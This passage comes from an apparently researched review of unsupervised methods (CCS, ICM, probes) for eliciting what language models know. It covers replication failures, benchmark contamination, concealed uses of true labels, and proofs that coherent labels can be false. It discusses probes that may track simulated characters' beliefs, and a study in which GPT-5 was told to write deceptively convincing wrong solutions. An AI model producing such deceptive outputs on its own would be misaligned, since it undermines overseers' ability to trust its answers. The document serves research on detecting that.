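Shrivastava and colleagues used an even cruder method for fine-tuning. They took the model's zero-shot predictions, fixed the contradictions between them, and trained the model on the result. This almost matched training on true labels for GSM8K-verification and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

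The coherence theory of Qiu and colleagues gives one reason why ICM and bootstrapping score similarly. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because random labels have no coherence to optimise and still produced much of the gain.

Probes gave a similar result. In a side experiment on several other datasets, Shrivastava and colleagues found that CCS did about as well as a probing method modelled on ICM, which was often close to a probe trained on true labels. CCS did much worse on Wen and colleagues' datasets, so its success seems to depend heavily on the dataset.

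Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that closing most of the gap to true labels on datasets like GSM8K and Alpaca is "not a very high bar". If so, 77% on GSM8K-verification is weak evidence for ICM in particular, because a method that would fail on a harder task could reach a similar score.

The supervised baseline was also low because the training sets were small. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on all of them, accuracy with true labels rose by about 10 points. The simple methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to about 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data.

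Generating new labels during training caused the collapse. Labelling everything once at the start avoided it, but then the larger training sets brought no improvement for bootstrapping or for consistent random-label prompts. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on the larger sets, so it may or may not have the same problem.

Part of this difference is expected, since tens of thousands of true labels can teach a model skills it lacked. But the claim that ICM matches true labels on GSM8K-verification should now be limited to training on about 2,500 true labels. The collapse is more worrying because it could go unnoticed without true labels.

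### Is GSM8K in the training data?

OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, and its problems and solutions have been online ever since. If they were in a model's pretraining data, the model might recognise correct answers from memory. Researchers call this contamination. Wen and colleagues could not search Llama's pretraining data, but gave four reasons not to worry much:

1. The pretrained Llama models were close to guessing with no examples.
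2. GSM8K-verification and TruthfulQA, in the form they used, ask for true-or-false judgments, which the original datasets do not.
3. Other researchers had found that Qwen, a Chinese family of models, improved on benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, a sign of serious leakage. Llama models did not.
4. The data for training the assistant was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data.

The first reason is weak, because a low zero-shot score could hide memorised answers just as it hides mathematical ability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the family that includes Llama 3.1, reports that the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model solves 57.2% of GSM8K problems when it writes its own solutions. The model scored only 48% at judging solutions because the zero-shot prompt did not make the task clear, as the effect of random-label examples also suggests.

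Because the format changed, the model can't have memorized the exact labels, but it could have memorized the answers. A model that remembers that the answer to the pencil problem is 5 can reject a solution that gives 4 without doing any arithmetic. The fourth reason doesn't apply to GSM8K because it concerns a different experiment.

The comparison with Qwen is relevant evidence about Llama, but other studies give a more mixed picture. Meta searched its pretraining data for runs of eight tokens that also occur in benchmark questions, and flagged 41% of GSM8K as contaminated. It then compared scores on the clean questions with scores on the whole set, and estimated that contamination had raised accuracy by 0.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the 70-billion one. Short overlaps can be coincidental, especially in formulaic word problems, and Meta acknowledges that every method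 of detecting contamination produces both false positives and false negatives.

If GSM8K leaked into pretraining data, it may have done so as early as the first Llama. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports substantial GSM8K contamination in that model's pretraining data. The same study found no GSM8K contamination that improved performance in the Pile, an older public collection of text.

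A different approach is to write new problems and see whether models do worse on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 problems commissioned in the style of GSM8K. Some models were up to 8 points less accurate on the new problems, and some in the Llama family seemed to be overfitted to GSM8K. The leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Even the worst-affected models could solve many of the new problems, so they had not merely memorised answers.

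*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, points out that such a gap could also arise if the new problems were harder in some way that nobody had controlled for. Zhang and colleagues had checked for this and found that people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes (4.4 against 4.1 on average) and could barely tell the two sets apart. A large difference in difficulty is therefore unlikely for people, but problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models.

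*ConStat* (2024) tested the original Llama 3 models, the immediate predecessors of Llama 3.1. It compared each model's score on GSM8K with its score on similar problems written by GPT-4 Turbo, using other models to correct for differences in difficulty. GSM8K overstated the ability of the 8-billion-parameter model by an estimated 5.5 points and that of the 70-billion-parameter model by 2.7. Neither result was significant at the study's 1% threshold, though the smaller model came closer, with a p-value of 2.3%.

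The most recent evidence comes from *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which applied a contamination test to four small models, including one from the Llama 3.2 series. Between 21% and 78% of GSM8K questions showed signs of memorisation, depending on the model, compared with none in a version of the same problems with redefined arithmetic operators. The paper presents this as confirmation that GSM8K partially leaked into pretraining data. The contrast is suggestive, but redefining the operators also changed the solutions, so possible prior exposure isn't the only difference between the two versions.

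Some of GSM8K probably leaked into Llama's pretraining data, perhaps raising the smaller model's score by zero to five points. That is far too little to explain the rise from 48% to 77%. Leakage would also help a model trained on true labels, so it need not favour ICM in the comparison. But it could make knowledge unusually easy to elicit on GSM8K, because the model would already have seen some of the answers, which is impossible for questions nobody has answered.

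### Wrong answers and saturated scores

Some of GSM8K's ground-truth labels are wrong, and some of its questions have no clear answer. One question describes ten stalls of cows and then refers to "the twenty stalls". In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 GSM8K questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 questions as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. Those 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives 5%.

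*KisMATH* (2025) reported a lower figure, about 2%. It compared the answers of OpenAI's o3 model with the official ones for 1,000 test questions, and found that 11 official answers were wrong and 9 questions were ambiguous. The estimates differ partly because the researchers had different standards for a bad question. Both methods also miss any question where the models' answers match a faulty official answer. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert in mathematics assessment reviewed questions that a statistical test had flagged, and found invalid ones that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

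Errors of this size make the 1.1-point gap between ICM and true labels on GSM8K-verification hard to interpret, but they do not overturn the results, in which both left more than 20% of the verdicts wrong. Wen and colleagues' labels may also contain mistakes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made when checking the intermediate steps.

GSM8K stopped being a useful measure of progress for leading models well before 2026. Top scores had passed 95% by June 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. Vendrow and colleagues noted that by early 2025 some developers no longer reported GSM8K scores for new models. Several percent of the questions are faulty, so 95% may be close to the highest score a model can legitimately reach.

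Yet real mistakes can go unnoticed when a model scores near the ceiling. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up samples from fifteen benchmarks, including GSM8K, and on most of the benchmarks no model they tested answered every remaining question correctly. People had dismissed these failures as label errors. The researchers could find the models' real mistakes only by checking the questions and answers by hand, which is feasible for school arithmetic.

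## Where do true labels enter an evaluation called unsupervised?

Researchers need true labels to score a method's answers, and scoring alone does not make the method supervised. But they also have to choose a direction, a layer, a prompt, a stopping point and a dataset. If they base these choices on the scores, the method benefits from the labels. Someone using the method on a task without labels has to make the same choices without that help.

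### Which side of the probe means "true"?

CCS and PCA sort statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy of both possible assignments on each test set and reported the higher figure. If one assignment gets 30% of the answers right, the reverse gets 70%, so they would report 70%. Wen and colleagues scored their CCS baseline in the same way.

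Under this rule, no probe can score below 50%. A user without labels could toss a coin to choose the side, but a probe that scores 70% under the rule would then be 70% accurate half the time and 30% the other half. The expected accuracy is 50%, however good the probe is.

Choosing a probe's direction takes only one bit of information, which a few labelled cases would often supply. If a probe is 90% accurate in its better direction, a majority of five random labelled cases will point to that direction about 99% of the time, compared with about 68% for a probe that is 60% accurate. Reporting accuracy in the better direction is reasonable if the aim is to show that a model's activations contain information about truth, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could use the probe without labels.

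Burns and colleagues also describe a way to identify the group of true statements without labels. It uses "and" to join two statements that the probe puts in different groups, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are birds". If the groups correspond to truth, exactly one of the two is true, so the combined statement is false, and whichever group the probe puts it in must be the false one. Negation cannot identify the true group, because a probe that swaps true and false throughout still gives a statement and its negation opposite values. But the swapped probe breaks the rule for "and", since it marks the combined statement true and one of its parts false.

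Burns and colleagues say this works in principle if the model can handle such combinations, but for simplicity they used the labels in their experiments. The method also assumes that the groups correspond to truth. A probe that has found some other property will still put the combined statement in one of the groups, and the user will get a meaningless answer.

ICM and bootstrapping don't have this problem, because they produce the words "True" and "False", which the model already associates with a meaning.

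### Picking the best layer

A probe can read any of a model's layers, and large models have dozens. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default. For models with an encoder and a decoder, they used whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss, which can be calculated without labels. Wen and colleagues found that CCS accuracy varied significantly by layer, and they reported the result from the best layer.

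Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if every probe is useless. Suppose a probe's answers to 100 statements are random. It gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Its score is on average about 4 away from 50, so the better of its two directions averages about 54%. If a researcher tries 20 independent layers in both directions, the best result averages about 61%. The increase above 50% is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items, as the table shows.

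| Test items | Direction and layer fixed in advance | Better of two directions | Best of 20 layers and two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 54.0% | 60.8% |
| 400 | 50% | 52.0% | 55.4% |
| 933 | 50% | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| 2,971 | 50% | 50.7% | 52.0% |

Most of Burns and colleagues' test sets had 400 items. The last two rows match the sizes of Wen and colleagues' test sets for Alpaca and GSM8K-verification. Wen and colleagues report 53% for CCS on Alpaca, which is about what a useless probe would get after this selection, but their 67% on GSM8K-verification is far too high to be luck. These comparisons are rough because neighbouring layers contain similar information, which reduces the effect of selection, while the model used for Alpaca has 80 layers, which increases it.

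A larger test set reduces the role of luck in choosing a layer, but it doesn't remove the advantage of choosing with labels. Suppose one layer's true accuracy is 67% and another's is 55%. Researchers with several thousand labels can reliably identify the better layer, while a user without labels may choose the worse one.

Random probes on real activations can also do better than random guesses. If true and false statements form two clusters, many random directions will partly separate them, and an evaluator can then use labels to decide which side counts as true. Canavan and colleagues therefore include an untrained random probe as a baseline. Comparing a trained probe only with 50% would attribute to training some accuracy that comes from the activations and from using labels to choose the sides.

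The selection in Wen and colleagues' experiments favoured CCS, which they were comparing with ICM, so it cannot explain ICM's lead.

### Choosing the wording

Prompt wording also affects accuracy. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tried three prompts on TruthfulQA. The default gave the question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The second added instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third presented these as instructions to a "Professor Smith". With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, both additions improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means clustering. Differences were less systematic in other models.

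Farquhar and colleagues argue that such details should not matter to a method that detects what a model knows, and that there is no principled way to choose between the prompts. A user could justify including a warning about myths in a test about myths, but only if they knew in advance that myths were the main danger. On an unfamiliar task, they may not know this.

Burns and colleagues mostly averaged over about nine prompts per dataset instead of choosing one. CCS's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, picking the best of nine would add almost 5 points to the average, more than the 4 points by which CCS beat ordinary prompting in their main comparison (71.2% against 67.2%). They did use labels to choose a prompt in one side experiment on how many examples CCS needs, training on the prompt with the highest zero-shot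 accuracy for each model and dataset.

Sometimes the model's output reveals a bad prompt without any labels. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts in Wen and colleagues' code ended with a space. Llama models usually process a word together with the space before it, so after a prompt that already ends in a space they tend to predict a number. Given "The capital of France is" and an extra space, the model continued with a distance from Spain instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained randomly labelled ones. Anyone could have found this fault by looking at the model's most likely next words, but measuring its effect on accuracy required labels.

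### Knowing when to stop

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca and the author-gender task with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled the full batch of 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy reached about 65% and gradually fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems to Shrivastava and colleagues.

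The Alpaca run would have looked like a success if they had stopped it at its peak. They decided that reporting the peak result would be unfair, because a user might not have good enough labels to find the peak, especially as the period of high accuracy was short. A user who let the run finish would have received a complete set of labels no better than guessing.

At the usual settings, ICM's score tends to fall even when the new labels are correct, so it is not an obvious warning signal. A user could divide the score by the number of labels, but would still need evidence that the result tracks accuracy.

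Mahbub, Pei and Feng had more success with ICM in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (June 2026), where they used it to predict the opinions of particular groups of people. They ran the search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest ICM score, which can be computed without true labels. Accuracy at predicting the most common survey answer in different countries was 71.7% with ICM's labels in the prompt and 71.2% with true labels. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

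Feng also co-wrote the original ICM paper, so this is not a fully independent replication. However, Alizadeh and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote that paper, also got good results with ICM on moral judgments. ICM can therefore work, but the failed reproductions show that a run with the published code and settings can fail. The researchers needed true labels to see how badly those runs had failed.

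The choice of model matters too. Mahbub and colleagues tested six models and found that the smallest, OLMo-3-7B, performed worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets. They suggest the model was not capable enough for the method. Without labels, someone using this model could have mistaken ICM's output for an improvement.

### How labels shape the data

True labels can also affect an evaluation before any method runs. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so both answers were equally common. For ordinary prompting, they adjusted the cut-off so the model gave each answer half the time, which raised accuracy by about 5 points on average. This adjustment relies on knowing the data are balanced. If only 100 of 10,000 cases were violations, the same rule would flag 5,000 cases, at least 4,900 of them harmless. Unbalanced training data can also harm the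 methods themselves.

Shrivastava and colleagues report that the GSM8K-verification test set also has two proposed solutions to each problem, always one right and one wrong. A method that uses this fact only has to decide which solution is better. Suppose its scores for right and wrong solutions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and it is 70% accurate when it judges each solution separately. If the scores are independent, it will pick the right solution from 77% of the pairs, without any improvement in its mathematical ability.

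Shrivastava and colleagues did not use the pairs this way in their main comparison, because a user may have only one solution to judge. They did enforce consistency on the training data, where problems could have more than two proposed solutions.

Canavan and colleagues filtered their GSM8K data to keep one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, which requires the true labels. The filter also excludes any problem whose available solutions are all right or all wrong. In real use, people may most need help when every proposed answer is wrong.

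In *Position*, Lao (2026) makes a related argument about computer vision, where researchers often call a method unsupervised because nobody labelled the images. People still decide which pictures to take and which to put in a dataset. For example, web searches for "cup" tend to return pictures with the handle on the right. Lao would keep the definition of unsupervised learning but asks researchers to state which parts of a system need no labels and which depend on human supervision or assumptions about the data. For unsupervised elicitation, researchers would report how they chose the direction, layer, prompt, stopping point and examples.

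### Labels inside TruthfulQA's consistency rule

On TruthfulQA, true labels may have helped ICM more directly. Each question comes with several proposed answers, and Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, however, the experiments used a stronger rule that required two answers to receive the same label if their true labels matched and different labels if they didn't.

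Suppose a question has four proposed answers, and only the first is true. There are 16 ways to label them, but this rule allows only the correct labelling and its exact reverse. If the model confidently labels one of the false answers as false, the rule determines the other three labels correctly, even if the model's own predictions for them are no better than guesses.

Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the largest European city that isn't home to its country's government. Its several proposed answers are all false, so the rule allows only "all true" or "all false". The answers contradict each other, so a prompt that marks them all "True" looks implausible to the model. This lowers the mutual predictability of the all-true labelling and pushes ICM towards the correct labelling, "all false".

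This leakage might explain some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA, but probably not most of it. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, ICM's results there were only moderately worse, and making zero-shot labels consistent was not enough to match true labels. But ICM was only about one point behind true labels on this dataset, so even a little leakage could affect the claim that it matched them.

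To avoid using labels, Wen and colleagues adjusted the weight α without any validation data and reran the algorithm on a file without labels. The rerun is good evidence that the algorithm did not read the labels directly, but it would not rule out the TruthfulQA leakage if the file still recorded which answers had to share a label.

Labels probably also influenced the design of ICM. For example, Wen and colleagues would have needed them to measure how badly the search did when it started with no examples. This is a milder use of labels than choosing a layer on the test set, because a user can start with the same number of examples on a new task, although that number may not work there.

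### The same choices in the 2026 stress tests

Canavan and colleagues built harder datasets to test whether earlier results were too optimistic, but they also used labels for some choices. For the fully unsupervised probes, they chose the direction with the higher AUROC. They took activations from the layer where CCS performed best on the unmodified GSM8K data. A user could choose the layer the same way, because GSM8K has labels, but would not know whether that layer was also best for a new task.

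These choices also affect comparisons between methods. The layer was chosen to suit CCS, which may put PCA at a disadvantage. Labels from the easy task determine which way the easy-to-hard probe ranks cases, while labels from the task being tested determine this for CCS and PCA. As a result, only the easy-to-hard probe can score below 0.5 by ranking cases the wrong way round.

Suppose a probe meant to detect malicious commands rates the harmless command as more suspicious than the malicious one in 80% of pairs. Its AUROC is 0.2, but after evaluators use the labels to reverse its direction, the reported figure is 0.8. This reversal raises the score only when a probe would otherwise do worse than chance. If that happens more often on the harder datasets, the tests understate how much performance these probes would lose in use.

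## Why can a coherent set of labels be wrong?

Unsupervised methods look for properties that correct labels should have, but incorrect labels can have them too. In the earlier example about lying and hacking, the labels "True, False, True, False" contained no contradictions and followed a single rule, yet all four were wrong. This is an identification problem, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer, so a method can work as intended and still return the answers to a different question.

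### Any yes-no feature can have a perfect CCS loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about this problem in CCS. The first applies to any feature that gives each question a value of 0 or 1, such as the correct answer (1 for yes) or whether the question mentions an animal. For every such feature, there is a probe that has the lowest possible CCS loss and gives the feature's value as its answer to each question.

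The proof takes two lines. Let the probe give each "Yes" statement the probability p(x⁺) = h and each "No" statement p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. Both losses are squares, so they cannot be any lower. The probe's answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is h.

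For example, the animal feature assigns the label yes to "Are cats fish?". The matching probe gives probability 1 to "Are cats fish? Yes" and 0 to "Are cats fish? No". These probabilities are confident and add up to 1, so the loss is zero. There are 2^400 ways to answer 400 yes-no questions, and each has a matching probe with zero loss.

A real probe never reaches a loss of exactly zero, because a sigmoid's output is strictly between 0 and 1. The second theorem also covers these imperfect probes. It shows that for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. We can construct it by replacing each of the original probe's two probabilities, p, with 1 − p wherever that probe disagrees with the chosen answer.

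Suppose the old probe gives 0.8 to a "Yes" statement and 0.3 to the matching "No" statement. The probabilities add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 away from 1. After the swap they are 0.2 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9, also 0.1 away from 1. Farquhar and colleagues had to correct an asymmetry in the confidence loss for it to stay the same too. The original version is low when one of the probabilities is near 0, but not when one is near 1. Their version uses the smallest distance from either probability to 0 or 1, which is 0.2 both before and after the swap.

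### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that training would produce these probes, or even that a linear probe could give the same answers. A linear probe's answers depend only on a weighted sum of activations, so it can probably produce only a small fraction of the 2^400 possible sets of answers.

If a model has more activations than there are training statements, a linear probe can usually fit almost any set of answers to its training questions, though an arbitrary set would not carry over to new questions. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on silent failure, found signs of this kind of overfitting. On new questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.4. These probes still answered most questions correctly, so their accuracy is hard to attribute to the consistency conditions.

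The theorems undermine one argument for CCS, that few features besides truth could satisfy its loss. Which feature a probe learns must then depend on other things, such as the prompt, the training procedure and how prominently the model represents each feature. In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that whether CCS finds truth is an empirical question.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

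Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with altered ones to see what CCS, PCA and k-means (which sorts the activations into two clusters) learn in practice. They ran each method from 50 random starting points on Chinchilla and two 11-billion-parameter versions of Google's T5, one of them trained to follow instructions.

In the first experiment, the model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of the prompt for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. With ordinary prompts, all three methods classified the reviews well when applied to Chinchilla. With the added words, their accuracy fell to 50%. PCA and k-means instead detected which word had been added, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

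The table shows how a CCS probe can learn this even though both statements in a pair end with the same word and the probe must give them opposite values.

| Last word | Statement says "positive" | Statement says "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is zero, as in the first theorem. Both columns average 0.5, so subtracting each group's average leaves the pattern intact. A linear probe can learn the pattern only if the model represents this combination of word and label along its own direction. In the discussion of their post, Farquhar and colleagues said they had seen such a direction in plots they left out of the paper. They regard it as speculation that models often represent combinations this way.

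The added words did not always mislead the unsupervised methods. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the correct answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word, and PCA and k-means still did well. The added words also had less effect with the instruction-trained T5, although some CCS probes learned the word. With the other T5 model, the unsupervised methods did no better than guessing on topics, while a probe trained on true labels solved the task. The model represented the right answer, but perhaps not prominently enough for an unsupervised method to find.

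The second experiment used a more natural distraction than the word "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her opinion of the review's sentiment, chosen at random as positive or negative, and asked the model for its own answer. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This took one mention of her opinion with Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, and several with the instruction-trained T5.

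Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the statement, rather than represent her beliefs. Either way, the result is useless to someone who wants to know about the review.

In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of three texts. In the altered version, she gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The model then saw a new text, which was about a company half the time, without being given Alice's opinion of it. With Chinchilla, nearly half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The other probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the right answer. PCA and k-means mostly answered correctly, and the instruction-trained T5 showed no effect.

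The statements in the third experiment had the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", so a probe that predicts Alice's wrong answer may be correctly predicting what she would say. Even so, the experiment shows how a probe can measure something other than what its user intends.

Other work suggests that truth can be prominent even when the model is meant to say something false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) trained models to answer falsely in some contexts and found that probes on their middle layers, including unsupervised probes, generalised well from truthful to untruthful examples. Burns and colleagues found that CCS stayed accurate when prompts misled the model into giving wrong answers. But *Still no lie detector for language models* tested CCS and a supervised method and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. These results suggest that unsupervised probes sometimes find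 truth but are not guaranteed to.

### Why a benchmark hides the problem

If correctness is the most prominent feature in a dataset, a method that finds the most prominent feature will appear to find truth. Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks often contain no feature more prominent than truthfulness.

Suppose the activation differences used by PCA vary in two directions. Each pair scores 2 or −2 in the first direction, depending on the correct answer, and 1 or −1 in the second, depending on something unrelated, such as the writer's tone. PCA picks the direction with the larger spread, which here is the first, so it is 100% accurate. It would still be 100% accurate if tone contributed 1.9 instead of 1, but at 2.1 PCA would pick tone and its accuracy would drop to 50%. A perfect benchmark score therefore doesn't show how close the method is to failing.

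Prominence also helps to explain why untrained probes can do well. Roger found that probes with random weights and no training averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. He had chosen datasets on which a probe trained with true labels was at least 90% accurate, and he used labels to choose each probe's direction. Trained CCS probes reached around 95% in the best cases, so training helped. But true and false answers were already well separated in the activations before training, and this may not be the case on a new task.

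A benchmark can also fail to distinguish two features when they agree on nearly every item. On GSM8K, "this solution is correct" and "a careful person would call this solution correct" should almost always agree, so probes that track either one will get nearly the same score. The two features differ more often on tasks that people judge badly, which are the tasks unsupervised elicitation is for.

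### Are there only a few truth-like features?

In 2022, before Farquhar and colleagues published their theorems, Collin Burns argued that a model may represent only a handful of features that behave like truth. Representing whether a statement is true and whether people would call it true might help a model predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it rarely would. Researchers could find one truth-like feature, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had a complete list. Choosing among eight candidates takes only three bits of information, and even 1,024 candidates would take ten.

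Burns suggests that some of those bits could come from questions that are too hard for people. On these questions, a feature for what people would say should give a probability close to 50%, while a feature for what a highly capable model believes should be confident. This seems plausible for unsolved problems that people know they cannot answer, but it would work less well where people are confidently wrong. For example, if reviewers would overlook a violation, a feature that predicts their judgment could be just as confident as one that tracks the truth.

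Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text can benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and many famous individuals. In their post, they add that a very capable model might also simulate other very capable agents, including one almost identical to itself that is mistaken about the point in question. Such an agent's beliefs would be consistent and confident, so Burns's test with hard questions would not rule them out. Some features might also appear only with certain prompts, so a search with other prompts would miss them.

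Attempts to count the features have been inconclusive. Roger trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the sequence. This shows that CCS doesn't find a unique direction, but Burns pointed out that the 20 probes might all be sorting statements into the same two groups. Two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions can have many different boundaries between them.

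Another of Roger's results supports that explanation. When he removed the single direction between the average true statement and the average false one, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. Twenty different directions are therefore weak evidence for 20 different kinds of belief. A better test would check whether the probes disagree on statements that are true but widely disbelieved.

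Farquhar and colleagues also lack solid evidence for their hypothesis. They built a dataset of claims linked to a political stance and its mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would pick up those beliefs, but got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They suspect the model was too weak or the code had a bug, among other explanations, and most of them remained 90–95% confident in their hypothesis.

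They were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with making AI systems safe, and 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They said they would become more optimistic if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates, or found an objective way to tell whether a list of features includes the model's own knowledge.

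### Does mutual predictability narrow the choice?

The first theorem is so general because the CCS loss scores each pair of statements separately and doesn't connect the answers to different questions. ICM does connect them, since Wen and colleagues require each label to be predictable from all the others. Coin-toss labels would score badly under this rule because the model could not predict them.

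Scoring labels by mutual predictability excludes nearly all arbitrary sets of labels, but it leaves every set that follows a rule the model can pick up from examples. Suppose ICM has 100 solutions to label. If the labels are correct, the model predicts each one with a probability of 0.8. If solutions ending in "Banana" are instead labelled "True" and those ending in "Shed" are labelled "False", the model predicts each label with a probability of 0.99. The mutual predictability P is about −22.3 for the correct labels and −1.0 for the word-based ones, so the word-based labels get the higher ICM score. The check for contradictions would not help if, in each pair of conflicting solutions, one ended in "Banana" and the other in "Shed".

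The words "True" and "False" may steer ICM towards correctness early in its search, when few examples have labels and the model relies more on what these words usually mean. Whether this is enough depends on how prominent the competing rule is.

Roger was at first impressed by the combination of consistency and mutual predictability, but he became more sceptical that mutual predictability contributed much after researchers he was mentoring ran further experiments. One reason to share his doubt is that, as Canavan and colleagues note, bootstrapping produced labels about as accurate as ICM's without ever calculating mutual predictability. ICM's benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence that mutual predictability identifies true labels, though the property may still be useful.

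### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues offered a theory of why coherent answers are often correct. They start from a standard problem in machine learning. A flexible model can fit a small set of labelled examples in many ways, most of which fail on new examples. Regularisation reduces this risk by penalising complicated solutions.

Qiu and colleagues measure the complexity of a set of answers by its description length, the number of bits needed to write the answers down. The code uses fewer bits for sets to which the pretrained model assigns a higher probability. A set with a probability of 1/8, for instance, takes 3 bits. The coherence score is the negative of this length, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description.

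The theory gives a guarantee for a learner that balances accuracy on N labelled examples against a penalty for description length. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy across all the questions is at least:

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2L + log₂ e

L is the description length of the correct answers under the pretrained model. If the model assigns the correct answers high probability, L is small and the guarantee is strong.

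Suppose there are 2,000 questions and we have labels for 1,000 random draws from them. If the model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99 after seeing the previous ones, L is about 29 bits and the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 64%, with 95% confidence. If the probability is 0.9, L is about 304 bits and the lower bound on accuracy is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The learner might still be very accurate in both cases, but the formula does not guarantee it.

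Qiu and colleagues also prove that, among regularizers of this kind, the model that most closely approximates the process generating the correct answers gives the best worst-case bound. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation because it has learned from the largest sample of data. They caution that a method with the best worst-case bound may still perform worse than others on typical tasks, and they did not directly compare the pretrained model with other regularizers.

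The guarantee also requires labelled examples, which an unsupervised user lacks. Qiu and colleagues respond that the pretrained model already contains this supervision, because its training text includes many correct answers. They conjecture that maximising coherence under that model may therefore balance accuracy and simplicity, but they support this with a heuristic argument rather than a proof. The proven guarantee therefore does not cover ICM or bootstrapping without labels.

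An experiment by Qiu and colleagues gives some support to the link between coherence and truth. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, and also deceptive ones that it was told to make incorrect but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. Qiu and colleagues also measured how much more probable solutions to related problems became when the model processed them together. On this measure, the honest solutions scored higher.

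This result is encouraging because the tiny model could hardly have solved the problems itself. But GPT-5 produced these errors on request, and errors invented for separate problems are unlikely to support one another. A shared misconception could produce the same mistake across related problems and make the wrong answers more coherent.

The choice of pretrained model also matters. Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of model from the Qwen3 family by checking whether answers that were coherent according to each model came from highly rated chatbots. The link between coherence and chatbot rating strengthened with model size, most for models trained only to predict text and least for those trained on human preferences. However, the ratings came from users' votes, so they are a poor measure of truth.

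If the pretrained model is a bad guide to the correct answers, coherence can favour the wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues write that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the new questions have nothing in common with the labelled examples behind the model. They argue that their method would not settle on just any consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory, because most such falsehoods contradict the training text and so score badly. They leave open whether the training text is enough to pick out a single best set of answers. The text offers the least protection against mistakes that it repeats, because a model trained on it may score the mistaken answers as more coherent than the correct ones.

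## How much performance is lost when the benchmark's easy conditions are removed?

Farquhar and colleagues showed that an added word or a character's opinion can mislead probes, but they didn't test prompting methods, and most of their distractions were artificial. Canavan and colleagues tested both probes and prompting methods on harder data. They argued that standard benchmarks are easy in three ways: no feature is more prominent than correctness, right and wrong answers are about equally common in the training set, and every question has a correct answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these conditions. Some changes barely reduced performance, but others led most methods to answer a different question from the one in the prompt, and no method did well on all the datasets.

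### The models and methods

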